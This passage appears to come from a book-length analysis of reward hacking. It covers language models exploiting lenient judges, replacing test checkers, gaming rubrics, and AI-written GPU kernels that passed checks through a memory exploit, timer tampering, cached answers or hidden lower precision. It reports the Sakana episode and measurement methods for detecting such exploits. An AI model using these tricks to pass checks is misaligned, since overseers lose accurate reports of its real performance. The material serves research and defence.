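Su then replaced the judge's long instructions, full of worked examples and special cases, with a five-line prompt for checking whether two answers mean the same thing. The exploit hasn't come back in many later runs. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because 15 of the 16 original runs had no problem with the old judge either. If each new run had a 1 in 16 chance of finding the exploit, 30 clean runs in a row would still happen about 14% of the time.

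### Why the training score isn't enough

Su's word matching is an example of the most common numerical test for exploits in language models. Researchers score the same answers in a second, stricter way and watch the gap:

gap = training score − stricter score.

The training score can't do this job alone, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, demonstrate. Their title refers to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is

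p(1 − q).

Suppose that during training the share of answers the grader accepts rises from 60% to 70%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong and pass only through an exploit rises from 10% to 30%. The training curve rises by ten points, but the share of correct answers falls from 54% to 49%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no program can detect wrong answers among the accepted ones using only the training record, even if the record includes every prompt, answer, mark and update. Every accepted answer gets the same mark, so training produces the same record whether those answers are right or wrong.

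This is consistent with Su's experience. Su suspected the curve because of a belief about how much a small model can learn, and that belief came from outside the record. Su then needed the dataset's correct answers to confirm the suspicion. This is close to the audits Moya and colleagues propose, in which someone checks whether a sample of the accepted answers is really correct.

### From game scores to stricter judges

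Researchers used this test on game-playing programs before they used it on language models. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained programs to play nine games without access to the score. As in the method Amodei described to Wiblin, a second program (the reward model) learned the reward from pairs of clips. In one experiment, the researchers froze a finished reward model and used it to train a new player. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real game score fell sharply.

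The reward model's scale was arbitrary, so the difference between the two numbers would have meant little. The warning sign was that the two curves moved in opposite directions. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploits only with frozen reward models. When the comparisons continued during training, new clips of an exploit could get low marks soon after it appeared.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied the same divergence more systematically. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. With five of the rewards, the true score fell as the agents became more capable, and with four of those the fall was abrupt.

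In one traffic simulation, the true aim was a short average commute, but the reward was for high average speed. Agents with small networks let a car merge onto the highway, while agents with larger networks stopped it on the ramp and left it there, which kept the other cars moving fast. This change in behavior showed up as a jump on a plot of score against network size, but an engineer watching the training curve of a single large agent might not have seen one.

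Pan and colleagues then tested whether a program could spot the bad agents without access to the true score. They gave it one trusted agent of moderate ability to compare with the others. At regular intervals, the program measured how differently the trusted agent and the agent being tested would act in the same situation, and combined these differences into a suspicion score.

Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector that averaged the differences, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, scored 88.9% on one traffic task, 52.7% on another and 45.2% on the pandemic task. Another used a different measure and took the range of the differences instead of the average. It scored 88.1% on the pandemic task but only 57.1% on one of the traffic tasks. Each detector did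 badly on at least one task, and an engineer wouldn't know in advance which one to trust.

The samples were also tiny. The pandemic task had six bad agents and seven acceptable ones, or 42 pairs, so 45.2% means the detector ranked 19 of them correctly.

Language-model researchers have mostly kept the two diverging curves but changed what the second one measures, because most writing tasks lack the true score that Atari games provide. For tasks that a program can check fully, the second measure is often a complete set of tests not used in training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a small testbed of this kind. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses rules for controlling access to computer systems, where a program can work out the right decision in every case. The gap between the training reward and the true reward is therefore exact for each answer, whereas earlier studies had to estimate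 it from separate tests. Training with an overly lenient checker gave a lower true reward than training with the exact one in every repeated run, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them.

For open-ended answers, the second measure is usually a stricter judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions. A cheap model (GPT-4o-mini) set the reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Three much stronger models from different companies checked the same criteria but did not influence training.

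To separate what training was teaching from mistakes that the weak training judge made from the beginning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that this judge had newly credited, and counted how many of these credits all three strong judges rejected. The share of rejected credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward.

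This was not visible in the weaker judge's score, which peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, while the strong judges' score levelled off much earlier. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450.

Three strong judges are expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. As training teaches the model to meet the criteria unprompted, the probabilities with and without the rubric should move closer together. The measure's correlation with the strong judges' score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. An engineer could have used the measure to decide when to stop training.

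### What a gap can't settle

A gap between the scores from a flawed checker and a secure one can appear without an exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed of about 750 coding problems, each with both kinds of checker. Many of the answers that only the flawed checker accepted turned out to be honest attempts with bugs that its tests had missed.

A small gap doesn't rule out an exploit either, because the stricter measure may miss the same flaws. When Mahmoud and colleagues used their better training judge, strong judges preferred the trained model's answers if they were given the rubric, but preferred the answers the model had given before training if they weren't. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Any judge that followed the rubric faithfully would have missed this, because the rubric mostly rewarded completeness.

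### How soon a model finds an exploit

In one public testbed, Qwen3-4B learned to exploit its tests in every observed run, within roughly 80 to 100 training steps. The testbed uses programming problems from the website LeetCode and has a deliberate flaw that lets a submitted program replace the function that checks it. The model earns the same reward for replacing the checker as for solving the problem. Before training, it tried this in 0.09% of its answers. After training, about 79% of its answers got past the checker this way without solving the problem.

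Not all models learn to exploit that quickly. In *Countdown-Code*, only two of eight models learned to exploit the checker during reinforcement learning. After training on examples that included some exploits, models that hadn't done so before learned to exploit it within 100 steps. EleutherAI struggled to get larger Qwen3 models to exploit its problems at all without asking them to.

The timing depends largely on luck. A typical training step on the LeetCode testbed uses about 256 answers. At a rate of 0.09%, the exploit appears on average once every four or five steps, so it will appear several times early in some runs and only later in others.

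A rare success can have a large effect once it happens. The training method used in these experiments, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If a share s of the answers succeed and the others get nothing, the signal for each success is

√((1 − s)/s).

This equals 1 when half the group succeeds and about 3.9 when only one answer out of 16 does. An exploit therefore gets the strongest reinforcement on problems that the model can't otherwise solve.

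Growth after that can look more sudden than it is. Suppose an exploit starts in 0.1% of answers and its odds double every ten steps:

| Step | Share of answers with the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 3% |
| 80 | 20% |
| 100 | 51% |
| 120 | 80% |
| 150 | 97% |

A training curve would look flat for the first 50 steps and then shoot up, even though the odds of the behaviour grew by the same factor at every step. Engineers who already knew which behaviour to look for could plot its odds on a logarithmic scale and see a straight line long before the jump.

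Prime Intellect measured how the starting rate affects the delay by secretly rewarding different words in stories about an ancient forest. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and reached half of them in 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. The odds of "midnight" doubled about every 3 steps on average, while the odds of "Tuesday" doubled about every 11, so the rarer word also grew more slowly. The two lowest starting rates are rough, because they would fit two stories with "copper" and one with "Tuesday" out of 640.

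The exploit rate at the start of training doesn't determine the timing by itself. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, with 33 combinations of model, problem order and training settings. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half the answers contained an exploit. Some models with a higher starting rate reached onset later than models with a lower one, and the timing also differed between repeated runs with identical settings.

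Sampling more answers per problem made the onset earlier, presumably because the model was more likely to stumble on the exploit. Starting with the easy problems, a common practice, also made it earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems together at the end, where correct answers are too rare to compete much with the exploit.

They mainly wanted to predict the onset before training began. Their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else for each problem, without running a language model. At each simulated step, it draws some answers and uses rules learned from real training runs to adjust the probabilities, including those for other problems.

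Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new combinations of settings. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Five real runs with the same settings as the target were off by 23.5%, which indicates how much onset varies by chance. They also used the simulator to choose problem orders that, in real training, delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with ordinary orders.

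The simulator learns from runs in which a detector has already labelled the exploits, so it can forecast when a known flaw will become a problem but can't reveal an unknown one. The models are also very small by current standards.

### Dating the start of a shortcut

Once engineers know about an exploit, they need to find out when it began so that they can go back to a clean version of the model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments in which the researchers could work this out, because they had planted the flaw. Their training score was

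clean score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus was 1 if an answer had a certain feature, such as praising itself or using favoured words, and 0 otherwise. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight experiments.

The researchers placed the onset at the first step where the average gap between the training score and the clean score was large enough and the feature was common enough among the top-scoring answers. Both thresholds are arbitrary, so they tried 12 combinations and used the onset step that came up most often.

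| Task and rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range over 12 thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Following instructions, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions, favoured words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Health questions, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Health questions, favoured words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
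| Health questions, friendly tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any exploit had become established. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

In one trial, an AI agent had to find when the exploit began in the instruction-following run with favoured words. It correctly concluded that the model was exploiting the score, but it compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and dated the onset to step 631, the last checkpoint. The exploit had begun at about step 116. An engineer who trusted the agent's date might have kept the model from step 600 as clean, although the exploit had been growing for nearly 500 steps by then.

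Comparing two checkpoints shows only that something changed between them. A better method is to measure how common the feature is at the midpoint, keep the half of the run in which it rises, and repeat. Seven measurements narrow 631 steps to about five.

This works only if the feature becomes and stays common. Each measurement also needs enough answers, because favoured words can turn up by chance. A gradual change has no single correct onset date. In the format run, the onset was 142 steps later with the strictest thresholds than with the most lenient.

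The researchers' best agent searched in roughly this way and misdated the exploit by 20 steps on average across the six runs. Simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the exploit in three of the six runs. When they were also given the training score, they missed it in the same three runs and dated it less accurately in the other three.

### Curves that look like learning

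Su's exploit was easy to notice because it began late, grew quickly and affected only one run. An exploit without those features may not be noticeable from the training curve.

An exploit can grow too slowly to produce a jump, and a slow rise can easily pass for ordinary improvement or noise. In EleutherAI's example run, the gap between the two checkers grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. In the format run, the shortcut took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers, probably because the small model found the required format hard to produce. When the researchers asked for that format directly, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

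An exploit can also grow alongside real learning. In the table above, the features with the highest odds ratios generally took hold earliest. The researchers attribute this to training reinforcing a feature along with the good answers it often appears in. For example, a friendly closing line is harmless in a helpful medical answer, and the model may produce more such lines because its answers are improving. By the time the closing line earns reward by itself, the score has been rising for a while for legitimate reasons.

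*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) gives an example from reasoning tasks. Training accuracy climbs steeply, as it would if the model were learning to reason, while accuracy on separate test questions stagnates or fluctuates. This is particularly likely when questions have only a few possible answers, such as true or false, because a model can often get the right answer without the right reasoning.

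An exploit that starts very early may leave no flat stretch of the score curve to compare with. The friendly-tone exploit began at step 68, when engineers expect the score to rise anyway. In an extreme case from Prime Intellect's forest stories, the word "whisper" already appeared in 83.59% of stories before training. If a flawed grader rewarded something that common, the score would start high and stay high, and comparing early answers with late ones would reveal almost nothing.

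*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studies an even earlier stage. Beigi and colleagues argue that before a model visibly exploits a flawed reward, training has already taught it to assess whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the grader will accept it. At that stage, the model may not yet have earned any points from wrong answers that the grader accepts, so its score may give no warning.

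Comparing a run with reference runs can also fail to reveal an exploit. Su's comparison worked because 15 of the 16 runs had not found the exploit. On the LeetCode testbed, every run found that testbed's exploit within about the same number of steps, so an engineer who repeated the training to check a surprising curve would have got a similar curve and might have felt reassured. A run in which the model can't replace the checker is a better reference, and training without that flaw produced almost no exploits. But an engineer would have to suspect the flaw before removing it.

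Testing the grader before training avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on the curve. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs to see where it fails. Fuzzing a grader means looking for wrong answers that earn full marks, much as Weimer recommended running an empty program against GenProg's tests. It can catch a checker that runs only the tests the model has seen, or one that accepts printed text as proof that a program works. It is less suited to a judge like Su's, which made its mistakes on fluent, well-organised answers that a fuzzer would be unlikely to produce.

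## GPU code reported as faster than the hardware allows

When the score is a program's speed, some running times are impossibly short because a chip can do only so many calculations per second. No such physical limit stops a flawed judge from marking 95% of answers correct.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said made common operations run 10 to 100 times faster on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI. Within days, outsiders found that the code didn't deliver such speedups, and Sakana apologised.

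### How the system earned its score

A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel, and programmers often write kernels in CUDA, a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe how Sakana's system worked on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 operations written with PyTorch. Language models first translated each operation into a CUDA kernel. The system then improved the kernel over ten rounds of artificial evolution:

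1. Show the language models up to five working kernels, from slowest to fastest.
2. Ask for four new kernels.
3. Reject any kernel whose output doesn't match PyTorch's.
4. Time the others and add them to the collection.

The score was the speedup, which is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's.

Most of the speedups were believable. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 operations, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those. A few speedups were much larger, including 57x for multiplying by a diagonal matrix and 112x for a three-dimensional convolution followed by two more steps. The 112x speedup appeared during translation, before the system had asked the models to make the code faster.

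### What the outsiders found

Users on X soon found that the system performed badly, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up*, a repost of a TechCrunch story. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI wrote that Sakana's code contained a subtle mistake. He added that getting "wildly different results" from two benchmark runs should have made the company stop and think.

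The story doesn't name the slow kernel or explain why anyone tested it. But a kernel produces nothing visible on a screen, so the suspicion must have come from the numbers or from reading the code. Beyer's second point is about an unusual spread between repeated measurements, which is a classic sign of an anomaly. Sakana had both this spread and the enormous speedups in its results when it advertised the speedups.

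*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company said the system had also found exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

The statement doesn't explain the memory exploit, but *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's creators at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes one that fits. The checker runs the PyTorch version first, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory, then runs the new kernel and reads its output from the same place. A kernel that does nothing is extremely fast and still passes, because PyTorch's answer is there. Halfacree reports that Sakana had a similar problem before the announcement and threw out some early results because the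 system had reused the results of an earlier PyTorch run.

An engineer could expose this trick by running the new kernel before the PyTorch version, or by filling the memory with junk values between the two runs.

### What Sakana corrected

Sakana closed many of the loopholes in its evaluation code and promised a new paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, expected the real gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which relays a Nikkei Asia story.

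Lange, Sun and colleagues published the new paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran a revised system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they left out the tasks with known loopholes. They also show kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50x to 120x.

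Removing very few fakes can cause a drop like that. If the average is an ordinary mean, three fake 110x speedups among 200 tasks would raise it from 1.49 to about 3.1. They would hardly change the median, just as the jackpots would hardly have changed the median Q*bert score.

NVIDIA researchers later reviewed the original kernels, which Sakana had published. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 KernelBench tasks. If the model rejected it, they moved on to the next fastest. The model accepted 52 of the 450 kernels it read and rejected the rest, either as exploits or because they only called PyTorch's own routines. The 52 had an average speedup of 1.13, using Sakana's own timings.

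### The shortest possible running time

Beyer's argument didn't rely on the chip's physical limits, but those are easy to check. A kernel has to do its calculations and move its data to and from the GPU's main memory. Even if it does both at once, it can't finish before the slower of the two:

minimum time = the larger of (operations / peak rate) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

Take the multiplication of two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. By the standard method, each number in the answer takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. There are 4,096² numbers in the answer, so the total is

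2 × 4,096³ = 137 billion operations.

A chip with a peak rate of 100 trillion operations per second needs at least 1.4 milliseconds to perform 137 billion operations. A reported time of 0.2 milliseconds can't be right, because the chip would have had to run at 687 trillion operations per second.

The memory limit is much lower for this kernel, which must read two matrices and write one. At four bytes per number, that is 201 million bytes, which takes 0.06 milliseconds at the NVIDIA H100's bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second. For simpler operations, such as replacing every negative number with zero, the memory limit is usually the higher of the two.

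The same calculation gives the largest speedup a legitimate kernel can have, which is PyTorch's running time divided by the minimum time. Hari and colleagues calculated this limit for their 59 tasks on an H100, and it averaged 7.46. The limit varies between tasks, and Sakana used an older version of PyTorch, but a speedup of 100 on a common operation was clearly worth checking.

### When the limit has to be recalculated

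A limit is only hard for the assumptions behind it. Chips calculate faster when they use less precise numbers, and their speed also depends on the clock setting. For the same matrix multiplication, Hari and colleagues and Stanford's lab give figures for the H100 that lead to quite different limits:

| Chip and arithmetic | Peak rate (trillion operations per second) | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Example chip above | 100 | 1.37 ms |
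| H100 at 1,500 MHz, TF32 | 375 | 0.37 ms |
| H100 at 1,500 MHz, 16-bit | 750 | 0.18 ms |
| H100 at full speed, 16-bit | 990 | 0.14 ms |

TF32 is a reduced-precision format for multiplying ordinary 32-bit numbers. A time of 0.2 milliseconds is impossible in the first two rows and possible in the last two, so an engineer needs to know which arithmetic the kernel used and whether the task allowed it.

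A different algorithm can also lower the limit. Strassen's method multiplies matrices in blocks, using seven block multiplications instead of the standard eight. Applied once, it reduces the 137 billion operations to about 120 billion, and the example chip's minimum time to 1.2 milliseconds.

Sometimes most of a computation is unnecessary. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along one diagonal, only rescales the rows of the other matrix. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, that takes about 17 million multiplications, so few that the H100's memory bandwidth sets the minimum time, 0.04 milliseconds. If PyTorch carried out the full multiplication at 60 trillion operations per second, it would take 2.3 milliseconds, or 57 times as long. Sakana's 57-fold speedup on this operation could therefore have been legitimate.

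The speedup of 112 is harder to judge. The task runs a convolution, normalises the output in groups so that each group averages zero with the usual settings, and then takes the mean. The answer should be zero for any input, so a kernel could skip the convolution and write zeros. Stanford's lab later repaired several tasks whose answers didn't depend on the input. Hari and colleagues found another such task, in which language models frequently discovered that the answer was always zero. They concede that skipping the work is arguably a valid optimization, but it isn't what the task was for, and they left the task out.

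The memory limit also assumes that the data starts in main memory. If a benchmark times the same kernel repeatedly on the same inputs, some of the data may still be in the chip's much faster cache. A legitimate kernel could then appear to beat the limit unless the benchmark clears the cache between runs.

### Benchmarks that check the limit

Stanford's lab recommends comparing results with the hardware limit but leaves users to do the calculation. Two NVIDIA projects from March 2026 automated it.

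In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) calculate a minimum time, which they call the speed of light, for each of 235 tasks. They clear the cache before every timed run and fix the chip's clock speed. If a kernel beats the minimum time, they inspect both the kernel and the calculation, since either could be wrong.

Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, as exploits. But the rejections came from other checks, in which they monitored the programs as they ran and had a language model read the code. They don't report how many submissions beat the limit, or how many of the 589 a person confirmed as exploits.

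| Exploit | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task allowed | 259 |
| Tampering with the timing functions | 134 |
| Doing the work where the timer couldn't measure it | 100 |
| Saving the answer during the correctness check and reusing it | 67 |
| Others | about 29 |

Checking a kernel's reported speed against the hardware's maximum will often miss the most common exploit, which is secretly using 16-bit arithmetic. On the H100, 16-bit arithmetic is at most twice as fast as TF32, so a kernel that uses it can beat the TF32 limit only if it runs at more than half of the chip's 16-bit peak.

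Hari and colleagues tested the limit as a way to detect exploits. They had language models write kernels for the 59 tasks, with 40 attempts at each, and flagged any kernel that ran in less than 90% of the minimum time. They assumed 16-bit arithmetic to avoid flagging kernels that used it legitimately. A language model also reviewed the code, and another program looked for kernels that only called PyTorch's routines.

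The three checks together removed between 7 and 314 of the 2,360 attempts in each version of the experiment. The speed limit rarely flagged anything, because most of the exploits weren't fast enough to break it. The exploits still distorted the results. In one version, the average speedup was 5.34 without the checks and 2.85 with them.

Other benchmarks use hardware limits mainly for scoring. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) describes two, CUDABench and Atrex-Bench, which measure how close each kernel comes to the limit.

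Implausible speeds have continued to expose exploits. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports several implausibly large speedups from AI agents. In one exploit, the kernel calculated the answer once and returned the saved copy from then on. The developers then added rules against cheating to every agent's instructions, and they consider these rules essential.

Hari and colleagues got mixed results from the same approach. When they told a small model not to cheat, the number of exploits the reviewing model found fell in two versions of the experiment, from 9 to 1 and from 35 to 19, but rose in the other two, from 3 to 11 and from 50 to 95.

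### Cheats that stay inside the limit

An exploit can easily stay inside the limit because honest kernels rarely come close to it. Suppose a kernel reaches a share u of the chip's peak rate and skips a share s of the work. It takes

(1 − s)/u × minimum time.

Under the threshold that Hari and colleagues used, a kernel that skips a fraction s of the work and does the rest at a fraction u of the peak rate goes unflagged as long as (1 − s)/u is at least 0.9. A kernel that runs at half of the peak rate can therefore skip 55% of the work without being flagged. In their tests, PyTorch's own kernels ran at about 13% of the limit on average, and a kernel with that efficiency could skip 88%.

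Code that copies a saved answer can take as long as code that calculates it. For example, replacing a matrix's negative numbers with zero has the same minimum time as copying a saved answer, because both read one matrix and write another. With matrix multiplication, the copying would be obvious, because it takes as little as 0.04 milliseconds on an H100, far below the minimum time for calculating the answer.

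Cheats are also harder to detect on very small tasks, because starting a kernel takes a short time whatever the kernel does. If starting it takes five microseconds and the minimum time for the task is one, a kernel that does nothing will appear five times slower than the limit. Stanford's lab found dozens of KernelBench tasks that ran in microseconds, and enlarged them so that most of the measured time would be real work. One simple operation went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The lab also advises investigating any kernel that almost reaches the limit, since real kernels rarely do.

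Some exploits don't produce implausible speedups. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes models that copied the PyTorch code they were supposed to replace. The copy is correct and has a speedup of about 1.0, which is enough to earn some reward in training. Checking for impossible speedups can't catch this, but automatically checking whether the model's own kernel ever runs would.

Changing the inputs catches another group of exploits, kernels that work only for particular input values. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) uses hidden tests and finds that models frequently write such kernels. It warns that the tests must stay hidden, because a model that learns which ones it failed could adjust its output to pass them without fixing the kernel.

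## False alarms: results that looked impossible and were real

Lehman and colleagues describe three cases in which researchers investigated a result they had thought impossible and found that it was real.

### A program with too few rules

Babak Hodjat was testing EC-star, a platform that spreads artificial evolution over many computers. As a test problem he used the multiplexer, in which some of the input bits form an address and a program must output the data bit at that address. Two address bits can pick out four data bits, so that version has six input bits.

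EC-star evolved programs that seemed to have too few rules to solve their task. The team suspected an exploit and tested one small solution on every possible input, expecting to expose a bug in the fitness calculation. The program got every case right, which confused them until they examined the code. The engine evaluated the rules in a particular order, and the program used that order to do part of the computation.

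The six-bit version illustrates how order can save rules. If every rule has to be true by itself, a program needs eight of them, because each of the four addresses needs one rule for an output of 1 and another for an output of 0. If the engine stops at the first rule that fits, five are enough. Four rules give 1 when the addressed bit is 1, and a final rule gives 0 in all other cases. Anyone who had worked out the minimum as eight would think a five-rule program was cheating. (Lehman and colleagues don't report the size of Hodjat's problem or the number of rules.)

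Hodjat's team had much the same reason for suspicion as Feldt, whose perfect landings came from a faulty simulator, but the team's fitness calculation was correct.

### An organism that never stepped off the path

The second case involves digital organisms like those in Ofria's replication experiment, and Ofria worked on this study too. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes organisms that each had a private grid with a winding path of food. An organism could sense whether its current cell held food, marked a turn or lay off the path, but it couldn't sense the next cell.

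Organisms that followed the path earned a bonus that made their code run faster. The bonus doubled with each new cell of the path, and each step off the path cancelled one doubling. Since an organism could detect the end only by stepping past it, the researchers thought the best strategy was to take one step past the end, which would halve the bonus, and then stop.

One of 50 populations evolved an organism that earned the full bonus on some paths. The researchers write that this surprising result led them to investigate. They describe the score and the organism's route together, so it isn't clear which they noticed first, though in Lehman and colleagues' account the perfect score came first.

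The organism counted its steps with a counter that started at 1, and it left its walking loop when the counter reached 128. It then turned back along the path, where extra steps carried no penalty. The number 128 was the position of one instruction in the organism's code. Around generation 9,625, a mutation had inserted an instruction earlier in the code and pushed this one into position 128. This value happened to suit the two right-turning paths in the experiment, both of which had 127 steps left after the third turn.

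The later retelling by Lehman and colleagues simplifies this result, describing an organism that stops exactly at the end of the trail. In the original study, the organism turned back instead of stopping, and did so only on right-turning paths. It took the expected extra step on left-turning paths.

Grabowski and colleagues also tested the organism on unfamiliar paths, where it did badly. It turned back before the end of a lengthened right-turning path, and it went the wrong way at the first turn of a new left-turning path.

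This makes the case harder to classify than Hodjat's. The organism relied on an accidental regularity in the paths, much as Ellefsen's networks relied on food and poison alternating, but Lehman and colleagues list the networks among the flawed fitness functions and the organism among the legitimate surprises. That seems fair, because Ellefsen's networks avoided the learning that the experiment was meant to study, whereas Grabowski's team was studying how memory evolves, and a step counter is a kind of memory. If the team had wanted an organism that could find the end of any path, the perfect score would have been misleading.

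### A robot that walked without its feet

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built a six-legged robot that could learn to walk again within two minutes of being damaged. It used a map of gaits prepared beforehand in simulation.

Every 30 milliseconds, the simulator recorded whether each foot was on the ground. The computer rounded the share of time each foot spent on the ground to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. With five values for each of six legs, the map had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and each cell held the fastest gait found for that combination. The search filled about 13,000 of the cells.

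One cell in the search's grid was for gaits in which none of the robot's six feet ever touched the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team thought this cell was impossible to fill. Some 2,600 other cells stayed empty, so another empty one wouldn't have stood out. But the search filled it, and the puzzled researchers watched the video. The robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. It started the test on its feet, but the simulator ignored the first few tenths of a second.

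In this account, the researchers clearly saw the number first and then found the explanation in the video. Cully and colleagues don't tell the story in their own paper, where a video caption mentions only "more unexpected forms of locomotion".

The filled cell could easily have had a more ordinary explanation. The simulator might have thrown the robot into the air, as Sims's did with his jumpers, or failed to register contact. The computer might also have rounded to the nearest value, in which case a foot could touch the ground in about 20 of the 167 readings in a five-second test and still count as 0 percent.

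On the physical robot, the same team automatically rejected implausible results. A camera on top of the robot estimated how far it had walked in five seconds, but the estimate could be wrong by several metres when the robot flipped over. The team therefore counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero.

The bound of two metres in five seconds is 0.4 metres per second, about the top speed of the best simulated gaits. The undamaged physical robot typically reached 0.32 metres per second, so the bound probably rejected few genuine results, if any. But a gait slightly faster than the simulator's best would have scored nothing, and nobody would have had a reason to watch it.

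### What it took to find out

All three teams had treated an expectation as almost a hard bound, and each expectation relied on a hidden assumption. Hodjat's team had overlooked the order of the rules. Grabowski's team had assumed that an organism needs to sense the end of a path to stop there, and Cully's team had assumed that a robot walks on its feet. When a result looks impossible, either the expectation or the measurement is wrong. Finding out which requires an inspection, and each of the three teams needed a different kind.

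Hodjat's exhaustive test was the most conclusive, because it showed that the program was correct on every possible input. Exhaustive testing is practical only when there are few possible inputs. A 6-bit multiplexer has 64 and a 20-bit one has about a million, but the next size up, 37 bits, has 137 billion.

Even a complete test covers only the conditions someone runs it in. Hodjat's program might fail on an engine that evaluates rules in a different order. Lehman and colleagues compare the program to a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip to tell two signal frequencies apart. The circuit worked perfectly after 5,000 generations, but only at the temperatures in the lab, and it depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip.

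Reading the code explained why Hodjat's program worked, which the test had not. Grabowski's team went further and replaced the instructions in the counting routine, one at a time, with an instruction that did nothing. The instruction that adds one to the counter seemed unnecessary on right-turning paths, even though the organism did its counting there. A step-by-step trace showed that without the instruction, the organism wandered off the path but still copied itself, which the test had evidently treated as a success.

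Video was the quickest method and worked very well for Cully's robot, because anyone could see that it was walking on its elbows. It would have been useless for Hodjat's rules. For Grabowski's organism, a picture of the route helped only partly, because on a familiar path an organism that counts to 127 and turns back looks just like one that can sense the end. The researchers could tell the two apart by lengthening the path.

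An inspection can also find that a result is genuine but useless. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that was twice as good as designs that earlier researchers thought were probably optimal. The calculation was right and the system met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

### How much a flag tells

Let p be the share of runs that contain an exploit, d the share of those that a check flags, and f the share of honest runs that it flags. The chance that a flagged run contains an exploit is

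pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 5% of runs contain an exploit, and the check flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 runs, it flags 40 of the 50 with an exploit and about 48 of the 950 without one. So only about 46% of the flagged runs contain an exploit.

If methods improve quickly, many more honest runs will beat the old records, and the check might flag 20% of all honest runs. It would still catch the same 40 exploits, but it would also flag 190 honest runs, so the chance that a flag means an exploit would fall to about 17%. Anyone inspecting every flagged run would have 230 to review instead of 88.

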